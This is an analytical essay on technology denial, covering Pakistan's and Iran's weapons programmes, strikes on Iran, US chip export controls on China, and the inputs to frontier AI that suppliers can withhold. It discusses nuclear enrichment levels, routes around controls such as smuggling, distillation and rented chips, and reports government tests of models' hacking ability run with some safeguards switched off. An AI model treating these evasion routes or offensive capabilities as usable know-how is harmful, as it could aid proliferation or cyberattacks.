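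A government can decide separately whether to make or buy each part of a programme, although the make-or-buy model treated the programme as a single purchase. Suppose a programme needs three parts that would each cost 1 on the open market. Smuggling costs 3 for any of them, while making them at home costs 2, 5 and 9. The government will make the first and smuggle the other two, for a total of 8. Denial has raised the total from 3 to 8, and if suppliers could also stop the smuggling, it would rise to 16. If a redesign then cut the cost of making the second part from 5 to 2, as carbon fibre may have done for Iran's rotors, the total would fall to 13.

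In this example the programme is one-third domestic only because smuggling is cheap, so the figure gives little idea of what the country could make if it had to. A better test is whether production continues after foreign supplies stop, which Iran is now partly undergoing.

### Iran after the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025. They attacked again from 28 February 2026, and that war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unclear. Iran had declared that plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. As of November 2026, the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant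 was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's highly enriched uranium seems to have survived the strikes. In February 2026 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms of it may lie buried at Isfahan, with perhaps 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Much of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Raising natural uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons, so a small hidden plant could complete the enrichment. Iran would still have to recover the material and build a weapon.

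The damage to the missile industry was broader. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) reports that strikes between 2024 and 2026 targeted more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites, as well as factories for materials such as carbon fibre and steel. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, quotes an American admiral who told Congress that the strikes had damaged or destroyed over 85 per cent of the industrial base for missiles, drones and naval weapons. Yet Croucher reports that, according to a Western official in November, Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half the rate before the war.

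These claims are compatible if Iran is assembling missiles from parts it made or bought earlier. Lamson thinks it could build hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones this way without having restored its factories. When those parts run out, Iran will need new ones from home or abroad, and it can sustain production only if its domestic industry or smuggling routes have recovered. A collapse in production would mean Iran was less self-sufficient than it appeared.

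Iran's foreign supply routes are changing too. The United Arab Emirates was Iran's largest source of imports, and 95 per cent of its direct non-oil exports to Iran in 2024 were re-exports. Iran then fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the Emirates between February and May 2026. CSIS expects trade to shift to the Caspian Sea and to Pakistan, which reportedly authorised re-exports to Iran in April. China is the most likely source of machine tools, and its products are mostly good enough for Iran's needs.

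The Middle East Institute reports that Iran's fast recovery after June 2025 surprised both the United States and Israel, which is a reason for caution about new forecasts. The institute expects rebuilding to be harder this time, but Iran is still trying to improve its arsenal, according to an assessment in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly developing new missiles despite US economic pressure*.

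### How much of the delay came from denial

There is no reliable estimate of how long denial delayed either country overall. The 1991 study implies that complete denial would delay a basic short-range missile by about four years. Denial was not complete for Pakistan or Iran, so the delay for that class of missile was probably shorter. It may have been longer for more advanced missiles, since both countries still import parts and equipment for them.

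Sabotage caused a more visible but apparently shorter delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly built, led Iran to replace about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around the end of 2009. American officials privately put the delay at 18 months to two years, but some outside analysts thought it was far shorter because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising. An explosion near Tehran in November 2011 killed the founder of the missile programme and 38 other missile engineers, but Iran went on testing new models. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes of June 2025 had set the nuclear programme back by one to two years.

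Political choice accounts for some of the longest delays. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its work on weapon design in late 2003. Iran went on enriching uranium for most of the next two decades without, as far as the agencies could tell, deciding to build a bomb. Denial had little to do with that restraint, except perhaps by making the whole effort more expensive, and fear of attack probably mattered more. Pakistan could probably have tested a weapon about ten years before it did, but it tested in May 1998 only after India had tested again.

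Suppliers' choices also mattered. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme. It restored the aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. Between the two cutoffs, Pakistan produced the material for its first weapons. Stricter enforcement in those years might have delayed Pakistan more than any extension of the control lists.

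Mismanagement is harder to judge. Pakistan let two rival organisations develop competing missiles, the Ghauri and the Shaheen, which wasted money but gave it a second option if one failed. Iran's long early struggle with centrifuges looks more like the badly run projects that Hymans describes. But having to rely on poor smuggled parts would also explain that struggle, so the Iranian case cannot settle the argument between Hymans and the defenders of export controls.

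### A target that is willing to pay

Bhutto said in 1965 that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would "eat grass" or go hungry to get one of their own. Denial cannot stop a programme when a government is this determined. In Pakistan, denial shifted the programme from plutonium to enrichment, cost the country money and aid, and drove it to secret barter. Iran's programme cost it oil revenue, and the country had to use inferior parts and live under sanctions for decades.

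Force has not obviously changed this. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American intelligence analysts judged in July 2026 that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. The strikes also ended most inspections. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), and inspectors have been unable to verify its near-weapons-grade uranium since June 2025.

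A determined target of export controls can also become a supplier. Khan's network sold Iran its first centrifuge drawings eleven years before Pakistan tested a bomb, and it later sold enrichment technology to Libya and North Korea. Each sale made it easier for the next country to build at home. The same could happen with AI if a government built a powerful model despite chip controls and then published its weights, because other countries could use the model without training their own.

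## Whether chip controls slowed or strengthened China's semiconductor industry

Pakistan and Iran had to smuggle much of what they could not make. China is harder to hold back because it already has a large electronics industry, and its government has been funding a chip industry since 2014. The United States and some allies have tried to keep it from buying or making the most advanced chips. By late 2026 China's best manufacturing process was still years behind Taiwan's, but Chinese companies had won a large share of their home market for chipmaking equipment and AI chips. They would probably have made some of those gains without the controls.

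### American controls with allied support

The United States imposed these controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and a few allies joined it. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, a telecoms company that also designs chips, on its Entity List. American exporters need a licence to sell to organisations on this list, and the department refuses by default for most Chinese ones. In 2020 it also barred foreign companies from using American technology to supply Huawei, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. In October 2022 it restricted exports to all of China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls in 2023.

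CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists impairing Chinese AI and supercomputing among the aims of the 2022 controls. A month before they took effect, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, as quoted in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*. By that standard, China could improve every year without the controls failing, as long as the leaders improved at least as fast.

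The United States has since relaxed part of the policy. In January 2026 it approved exports to China of the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, under strict conditions.

### Why lithography is the bottleneck

Factories build chips in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, they deposit material, print a pattern on it with light, a step called lithography, and etch away the unneeded material. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same space. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process after a length, such as 7 nanometres (nm), and newer processes have smaller numbers.

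*Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Kwang and Lee, 2026) describes the two kinds of lithography machine that matter most here. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. The better DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which prints much finer patterns in fewer steps. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China.

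A factory without EUV can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another with a DUV machine. Each extra printing takes machine time and has to line up with the last, so errors are more likely and the yield, the share of chips that work, is lower.

A factory can master a process with older machines and still produce few working chips. In an invented example, a chip has ten very fine layers and each printing succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If an EUV machine prints each layer once, 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, of the chips will work. If an older DUV machine needs four printings per layer, the yield falls to 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. The DUV factory also makes 40 printings per chip instead of 10, so it needs about 60 printings for each working chip, compared with 11 for the EUV factory.

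### Chinese chipmaking in late 2026

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the Kirin 9030 processor for Huawei's phones using N+3, its most advanced known process. Ariel Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (July 2026) reports on a teardown of the chip, which found that N+3 packs transistors more densely than SMIC's earlier processes but still belongs to the 7 nm class. The teardown also found that the chip is significantly less efficient than its foreign rivals.

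Estimates of SMIC's lag depend on what they measure. MERICS puts it at roughly five years, based on when SMIC and Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, each first produced 7 nm chips. But TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018, and eight years later SMIC had improved its 7 nm process but not moved beyond that class. The research company SemiAnalysis, cited by Kwang and Lee, likened the Kirin 9030 Pro's performance at its launch in late 2025 to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Good design can make up for some of the weakness in manufacturing, which may be why the chip seems less far behind than the process used to make it. SMIC does not publish its yield, so outsiders cannot tell how much repeated patterning costs it.

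Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that a shortage of manufacturing capacity limits Chinese AI chips more immediately than design does. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue rose 36.1 per cent from a year earlier, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8 per cent of it from China, according to company figures that Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state newspaper Global Times. These figures cover all of SMIC's products, and the "AI-related" chips that SMIC credited for the growth included memory and controller chips, so the figures do not show how many AI processors it made.

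Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) in 2026. Huawei would package these dies into AI processors. But this is an estimate of capacity, and one processor may need several dies as well as special memory.

Reported sales are much lower. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, and at least nine Chinese companies have passed 10,000 shipments or orders, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. For scale, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Huawei plans to have its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to the Global Times article *China's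 chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma 2026). An earlier launch will not produce more chips unless Huawei also gets more manufacturing capacity.

MERICS reports that China's share of the world memory market rose from 0.6 to 5 per cent in four years, mainly because of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). CXMT mostly made older kinds of memory but was aiming to make the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. In September 2026 it announced mass production of its fifth-generation technology, starting with two chips of a type used in phones.

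China has moved further with DUV lithography than with EUV. SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine in September 2025. By July 2026, China had started producing such machines for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). An analyst told Kwang and Lee that the challenge now is to make the machines reliably, keep improving them and achieve competitive yields.

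The evidence on EUV is thinner. CSIS relays reports that former ASML engineers built an EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines, but CSIS does not report that the machine has made working chips. In October 2026 a separate company, Langdao, unveiled an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source is three to five years from mass production and that the main difficulties are low power and long-term stability. A weak source prints each wafer more slowly, and a complete machine also needs precise mirrors and positioning systems.

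| Segment | Technology | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | 7 nm class, which TSMC reached in 2018 | SMIC close to full capacity, with 15 AI chip companies competing for its 7 nm lines |
| Memory | Fifth-generation CXMT chips in production | About 5 per cent of the world market |
| Chipmaking equipment | Probably sold mostly for older processes | 35 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025 |
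| Immersion DUV machines | In production since about mid-2026 | Limited |
| EUV machines | A reported prototype and a separate 15-watt light source | None in commercial use |

### How the controls created protected demand

Chinese chipmakers used to have little reason to buy Chinese equipment, because foreign machines were better and an unproven machine could ruin a factory's wafers. CSIS reports that the government had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, and that domestic equipment makers had only about 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened.

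The controls also made it risky to rely on foreign suppliers. A chipmaker that might lose access to American machines has a reason to buy a worse Chinese one as insurance. The Chinese supplier then earns money for research and learns how its machine performs in a working factory, which helps it build a better one. In the make-or-buy model, this learning lowers the cost of building at home.

The equipment figures fit this account. Chinese suppliers' share of China's chipmaking equipment market rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, and reached 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition. American toolmakers told CSIS researchers in 2025 that their sales to China were growing much more slowly than they otherwise would because Chinese chipmakers were replacing American machines. Many of those sales were still rising, so the departure of foreign suppliers does not by itself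 explain the Chinese suppliers' gains.

The figures for AI chips are harder to interpret, because the domestic share can rise even during a severe shortage. CSIS cites a projection by the market research company TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have half of their home market in 2026. Suppose that Chinese buyers used to get 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones a year, and that controls cut the foreign supply to 20 while domestic output doubled to 20. The domestic share would rise from 10 to 50 per cent, but buyers would have only 40 chips instead of 100.

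Investors have also backed companies that hope to replace foreign technology. In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* reported on a Morgan Stanley analysis that the South China Morning Post had covered. The bank examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 targeted a technological chokepoint, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely tied to the chip supply chain.

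Despite TechRadar's headline, this analysis counts companies that are trying to remove chokepoints, not chokepoints they have removed. A company can sell shares long before its product matches the foreign one, and some of these companies will fail.

Beijing now also protects demand for domestic chips. It reportedly told telecom operators in 2024 to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. After Washington approved H200 exports to China, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and it was reportedly planning to cap imports of advanced AI chips. Unlike Australia, which dropped its home-grown electronic warfare equipment once it had access to American technology, China has kept supporting its substitutes.

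### How the controls kept China behind

Defenders of the chip controls argue that they delay China. FDD (2025), for example, argues that well-designed controls give the United States time to deploy its own AI faster. CSIS thinks the controls have mainly encouraged self-sufficiency, but it accepts that equipment restrictions have kept China from producing chips much more advanced than 7 nm in the near term.

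Differences between segments also support the defenders' case. Chinese companies have gained most in older chips and the equipment for making them, where the controls are weaker or do not apply. They have made the least commercial progress in EUV, which China cannot import. But EUV is also the hardest technology to copy, so Chinese companies would probably have been slowest there anyway.

Other evidence that the controls slowed China's semiconductor industry is weaker than it looks. China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022, and CSIS says the fall followed the imposition of the controls. But the countrywide controls began only in October, so they cannot explain most of a fall measured over the whole year.

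The controls also leave China able to produce more chips, because it can still buy and upgrade many older lithography machines, as Fedasiuk and Torres point out. Fedasiuk and Torres propose that the United States and its allies control machines by technical performance, presume denial of export licences for the whole country instead of for particular factories, and restrict servicing of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines already in China. Such complex machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so suppliers keep some influence over them after the sale.

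If China gets enough DUV machines, it could remain behind in process technology and still have a great deal of compute. Three chips, each with a third of the performance of a better chip, can in principle do the same work, although they use more electricity and need more connections between them. In the earlier example, each working chip took more than five times as many printings with DUV as with EUV, so making three chips to match one better chip would take about 16 times as many printings. This is expensive, but a government that cares more about supply than profit might pay for it. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips abroad, though the American rule of November 2026 limits this.

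### What happened to Chinese companies

Economists have compared Chinese companies affected by export controls with similar ones that were not. The clearest evidence of substitution comes from an older policy, a 2007 American rule on civilian goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 types of product, but officials removed 18 before it took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that had imported the 59 controlled types with companies that had imported only the 18 removed types.

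After the rule, the affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. Spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1 per cent and patent applications by 41.3 per cent. The increase was concentrated in non-state companies, so government orders alone are less likely to explain it.

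Patent applications in the restricted technologies rose even more among domestic suppliers of the controlled goods, by 361 per cent. The number of applications was probably low to begin with, because the chance that a supplier applied for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Officials had removed the 18 products partly because they were less useful to the military or easier to get elsewhere, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways.

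Studies of the Entity List give less support to the idea that denying companies technology strengthens them. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, found that listed companies produced fewer patents and that other inventors cited those patents less. The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and it was smaller for companies that had many patents before they were listed. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in listed companies' R&D spending, either in total or relative to company size.

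*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listed companies shrank considerably compared with similar unlisted ones, and that electronics and computer companies lost revenue especially fast. But it found no significant change in profit or in solvency, the ability to meet debts.

| Study | Companies compared | Years | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
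| Liu and colleagues | Importers of 59 controlled types of product and importers of 18 uncontrolled types | 2001–2013 | R&D up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 listed companies and similar unlisted ones | 2006–2021 | Fewer patents, of lower quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Listed companies and matched unlisted ones | 2015–2022 | No rise in R&D |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed companies and similar unlisted ones | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, staff down 33%, assets down 36% |

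The large revenue loss does not mean that Chinese industry shrank by nearly as much. If a customer moves its orders from a listed company to an unlisted Chinese competitor, the comparison counts the move twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other. Listed companies may also have moved business to new affiliates that do not appear in the data. But the sample leaves out companies that closed soon after they were listed, which would make the harm look smaller than it was.

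The listed companies in the sample had an average of only about 640 employees before they were added to the Entity List, so the results are a poor guide to national champions. SMIC is also on the list, yet it reported record revenue in 2026. State support and a shortage of alternatives can protect a company of that importance in ways a small supplier cannot expect.

The studies disagree most about R&D. Albertson and colleagues cite several papers that found more research or patenting after companies were listed, contrary to the findings of Cao and colleagues and of Hayakawa and Yang. The difference between the 2007 rule and the Entity List may explain part of the disagreement. A company that loses one imported component knows what it has to replace, whereas a listed company can lose many suppliers, research partners and customers at once.

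Findings are more consistent for companies further up the supply chain. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply technology to the restricted fields, which resembles how domestic suppliers responded to the 2007 rule. Export controls may therefore hurt the companies they target but help those companies' Chinese suppliers.

Patent data also suggest that less American knowledge reached China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared technical fields that American policy restricted with unrestricted ones. American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in the restricted fields, while applications from Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. But American companies may have stopped patenting inventions in China because they could no longer sell them there.

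None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2022 controls. Those controls apply to advanced chips and equipment sold to anyone in China, so every Chinese chipmaker faces them and there is no obvious unaffected group for comparison.

### What would have happened without the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before it lost access to them. The government adopted a national chip policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry. It aimed for domestic suppliers to meet 70 per cent of China's demand for chips by the end of 2025, but they met about 30 per cent.

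Both sides can cite the missed self-sufficiency target. State money had achieved little in some segments before the controls began, which suggests that the controls helped the industry develop. But even with both, China remained far short of self-sufficiency.

The estimated effect of the controls on China's chipmaking equipment industry depends on what would have happened without them. Chinese suppliers reached 35 per cent of their home market in 2025. The controls account for 20 percentage points of that share if suppliers would otherwise have stayed at 15 per cent, but only 5 if they would have met the government's 30 per cent target anyway. The slow growth before 2021 makes the larger figure more plausible, although earlier investment in research and factories might have started to produce results at about the same time.

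Other Chinese industries grew without being denied foreign technology. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that China came to dominate equipment for making solar cells, which nobody had restricted, and that state funding for Naura and AMEC, two leading makers of chip equipment, predates the 2022 controls. It also describes how Tesla helped Chinese suppliers of electric car parts grow in scale and sophistication. Those suppliers now sell to Tesla's competitors, which also employ many of Tesla's early Chinese staff. Open trade can therefore strengthen a future competitor too, by giving it customers, training and foreign technology to learn from.

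Evidence from older chips supports the same conclusion. China's capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and China now has about half of the world's capacity. Much of that period came before the 2022 controls, which targeted more advanced chips. State support was evidently enough to build a large industry where the technology was available.

Advanced chips are different because Chinese firms could not buy the necessary EUV machines at any price. Without the restrictions, SMIC could have ordered them from ASML and would probably have moved beyond the 7 nm class by now. It might still have been several years behind TSMC, which has more experience. If, for example, SMIC is eight years behind and would otherwise have been five, the controls have delayed it by three years.

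So far, the controls have probably helped Chinese equipment makers and hurt Chinese chipmakers. SMIC would have better machines if it could import them, but the companies trying to replace those machines would then have fewer customers. The balance could change if Chinese EUV machines become good enough for mass production. Langdao's light source, which is only one part of such a machine, is unlikely to reach that stage before about 2029, and ASML and its customers will have moved to newer technology by then.

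Years of denial have also given China a reason to prepare for the kind of trade threat that Salib and Goldstein propose.

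## How much frontier AI depends on inputs that suppliers can withhold

Although China's best chipmaking process is years behind Taiwan's, its best AI models are only months behind America's. Chinese developers have kept the gap small by using foreign chips, learning from American models and improving their training methods. American suppliers can withhold some of these inputs much more easily than others. In November 2026, the US government and leading AI companies were trying to withhold several at once.

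### The gap in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a common index. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no one had released a better open-weight model in the 29 days since.

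Other estimates are longer. Finke's figure was about seven months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of up to nine. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A percentage is hard to convert into time. On Raschka's index, Kimi's score was 8 per cent below the leader's, which corresponded to three months.

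Raschka's method probably understates the American lead, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A general index can also hide a larger gap in a particular dangerous skill. In July, British and American government testers compared an earlier model, Kimi K3, with closed American models on hacking tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models succeeded about 20 times on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some safeguards on the American models, so the results show the most those models can do, which is more than ordinary customers get.

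### Which inputs a supplier can withhold

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats computing power, the security of model weights and the secrecy of algorithms as separate ways to control AI development. Developers also need skilled people. Renting chips in another country can partly replace owning them, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can partly replace inventing methods.

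| Input | How a supplier withholds it | How long denial can last | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuses to export chips and the machines for making them | Years | Domestic chips, smuggled chips, rented chips |
| Rented chips | Ends the rental | As long as data centres comply | Chips at home, or smaller rentals |
| A model's outputs | Blocks the customer's account | Until the customer finds another way in | Outputs of open-weight models |
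| Model weights | Keeps them secret | Until someone publishes or steals them | Open-weight models a few months behind |
| Algorithms | Stops publishing research | Probably months | Independent discovery, leaks, recruitment |
| Skilled people | Restricts whom they may work for | Years, for skills that take practice | People trained at home |

The durations are rough judgements. Nobody has measured them input by input, and the inputs partly replace one another.

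### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese companies can now train large models without American chips. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report that relays the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives three examples. China Telecom trained its 285-billion-parameter Xing 4.1 Preview entirely on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, using Chinese software. Meituan, a food delivery company, finished training LongCat 2.0 in June on 50,000 Chinese chips. ByteDance also used Chinese chips to pretrain its Seed-OSS model, although pretraining is only the first stage of training.

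These projects show that the chips work at scale, but none of the three models is China's strongest. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as China Telecom's model, and Moonshot still relies on computing abroad. Meituan's 50,000 chips are only about a quarter of 1 per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide count.

Chinese developers complain openly about the shortage. Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, said in December that a lack of compute was the biggest constraint on developing its M4 model, and gave the model 50 marks out of 100. A Chinese brokerage found that leading developers plan to adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster, but that training advanced models on them remains a major challenge because each chip is slower than Nvidia's (Yicai Global, *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*, 2026).

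Software makes switching chips harder. Most AI companies have built their models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a developer who switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite a lot of code. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has developed the FlagOS system to reduce this work. It supports 35 types of chip from 21 manufacturers.

Withholding chips hinders training new models more than running finished ones. Running a model needs fewer chips working closely together, and analysts quoted in Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, say that Chinese processors can already handle many such tasks. They expect a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to speed up the switch to domestic chips. One of them, Xiang Ligang, thinks the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could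 persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. The Global Times, which published the article, usually stresses Chinese self-sufficiency, so its acknowledgement that the gap may last is somewhat more credible.

### Renting chips abroad

A buyer can keep using a chip for years after the supplier stops selling, but a data centre operator can end a rental at once. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could use data centres in other countries to rent large numbers of American chips that they could not import. The American remote-access rule now requires licences for such rentals above a certain amount of compute.

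The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to a law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre imports chips for another purpose and later rents them to Chinese companies.

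A rental below the threshold is still useful. At the speed Scher and colleagues assumed, 760 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. The rule therefore restricts frontier training much more than it restricts catching up with older models.

Under the rule, officials will review licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial, and companies need no licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Enforcement may be difficult because the rule covers indirect access and indirect ownership, so a data centre has to find out who owns each customer and who else gets access through it.

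Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose that, by Raschka's measure, each new Moonshot model arrives 64 days behind the frontier. With a release every six months, the lag would grow to about 246 days before the next one and average about five months. With a release every year, it would grow to 429 days and average about eight months. China's overall lag would increase by less if other Chinese companies released strong models in between, or by more if Moonshot's slower releases also arrived further behind.

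Some delays may have other causes. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of GLM-5.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to the rule and to American companies' blocks on distillation. But that report appeared only a week after the rule took effect, when existing rentals had most of their 90 days left. Data centres may have cut off customers early, or the blocks may have mattered more than the rule.

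### Learning from American models

A developer who uses distillation sends a stronger model many questions and trains a new model to imitate the answers. The new model gets worked solutions to problems it might otherwise have needed far more computing to solve. Distillation still requires chips, and imitation alone is unlikely to make the new model better than the one it imitates, but distillation can make catching up much cheaper.

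Chinese organisations use distillation widely. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated methods of using American models' outputs. *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an analysis contributed to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, says that Chinese developers caught up quickly through good engineering and distillation, and that their current problems include limited compute and a narrowing channel for distillation.

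Here the supplier is a company selling a service, so it can restrict distillation without an export law. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against it. But a query meant to collect training data can look like any other customer's, and a developer can keep using the answers it has already collected after its account is closed. A company could stop distillation completely only by withdrawing the model from everyone. Anthropic briefly withdrew two models in June 2026, but it did so because of an American order to license foreign users. A developer can also distil an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can see or stop it.

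Published weights are the hardest input to withhold, because nobody can recall the copies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists nine key open-weight releases between January 2025 and July 2026, eight of them Chinese. Amazon has since released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, which was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 1 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months, wherever their developers are based.

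A state that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters is stored in four bits, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Holding them in working memory would take at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost a little over half a million dollars at 2025 prices. Chip controls that keep a country from training a frontier model may therefore not keep it from using one that is a few months old.

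### How fast algorithms make up for missing chips

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, twice the rate Scher and colleagues assumed.

Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the leader's compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, then after t years its chips can do as much as 6^t times as many chips can today. It matches today's leader when 6^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it takes about 2.1 years. Both estimates assume that the developer obtains the same advances as the leader, which will have improved further by then.

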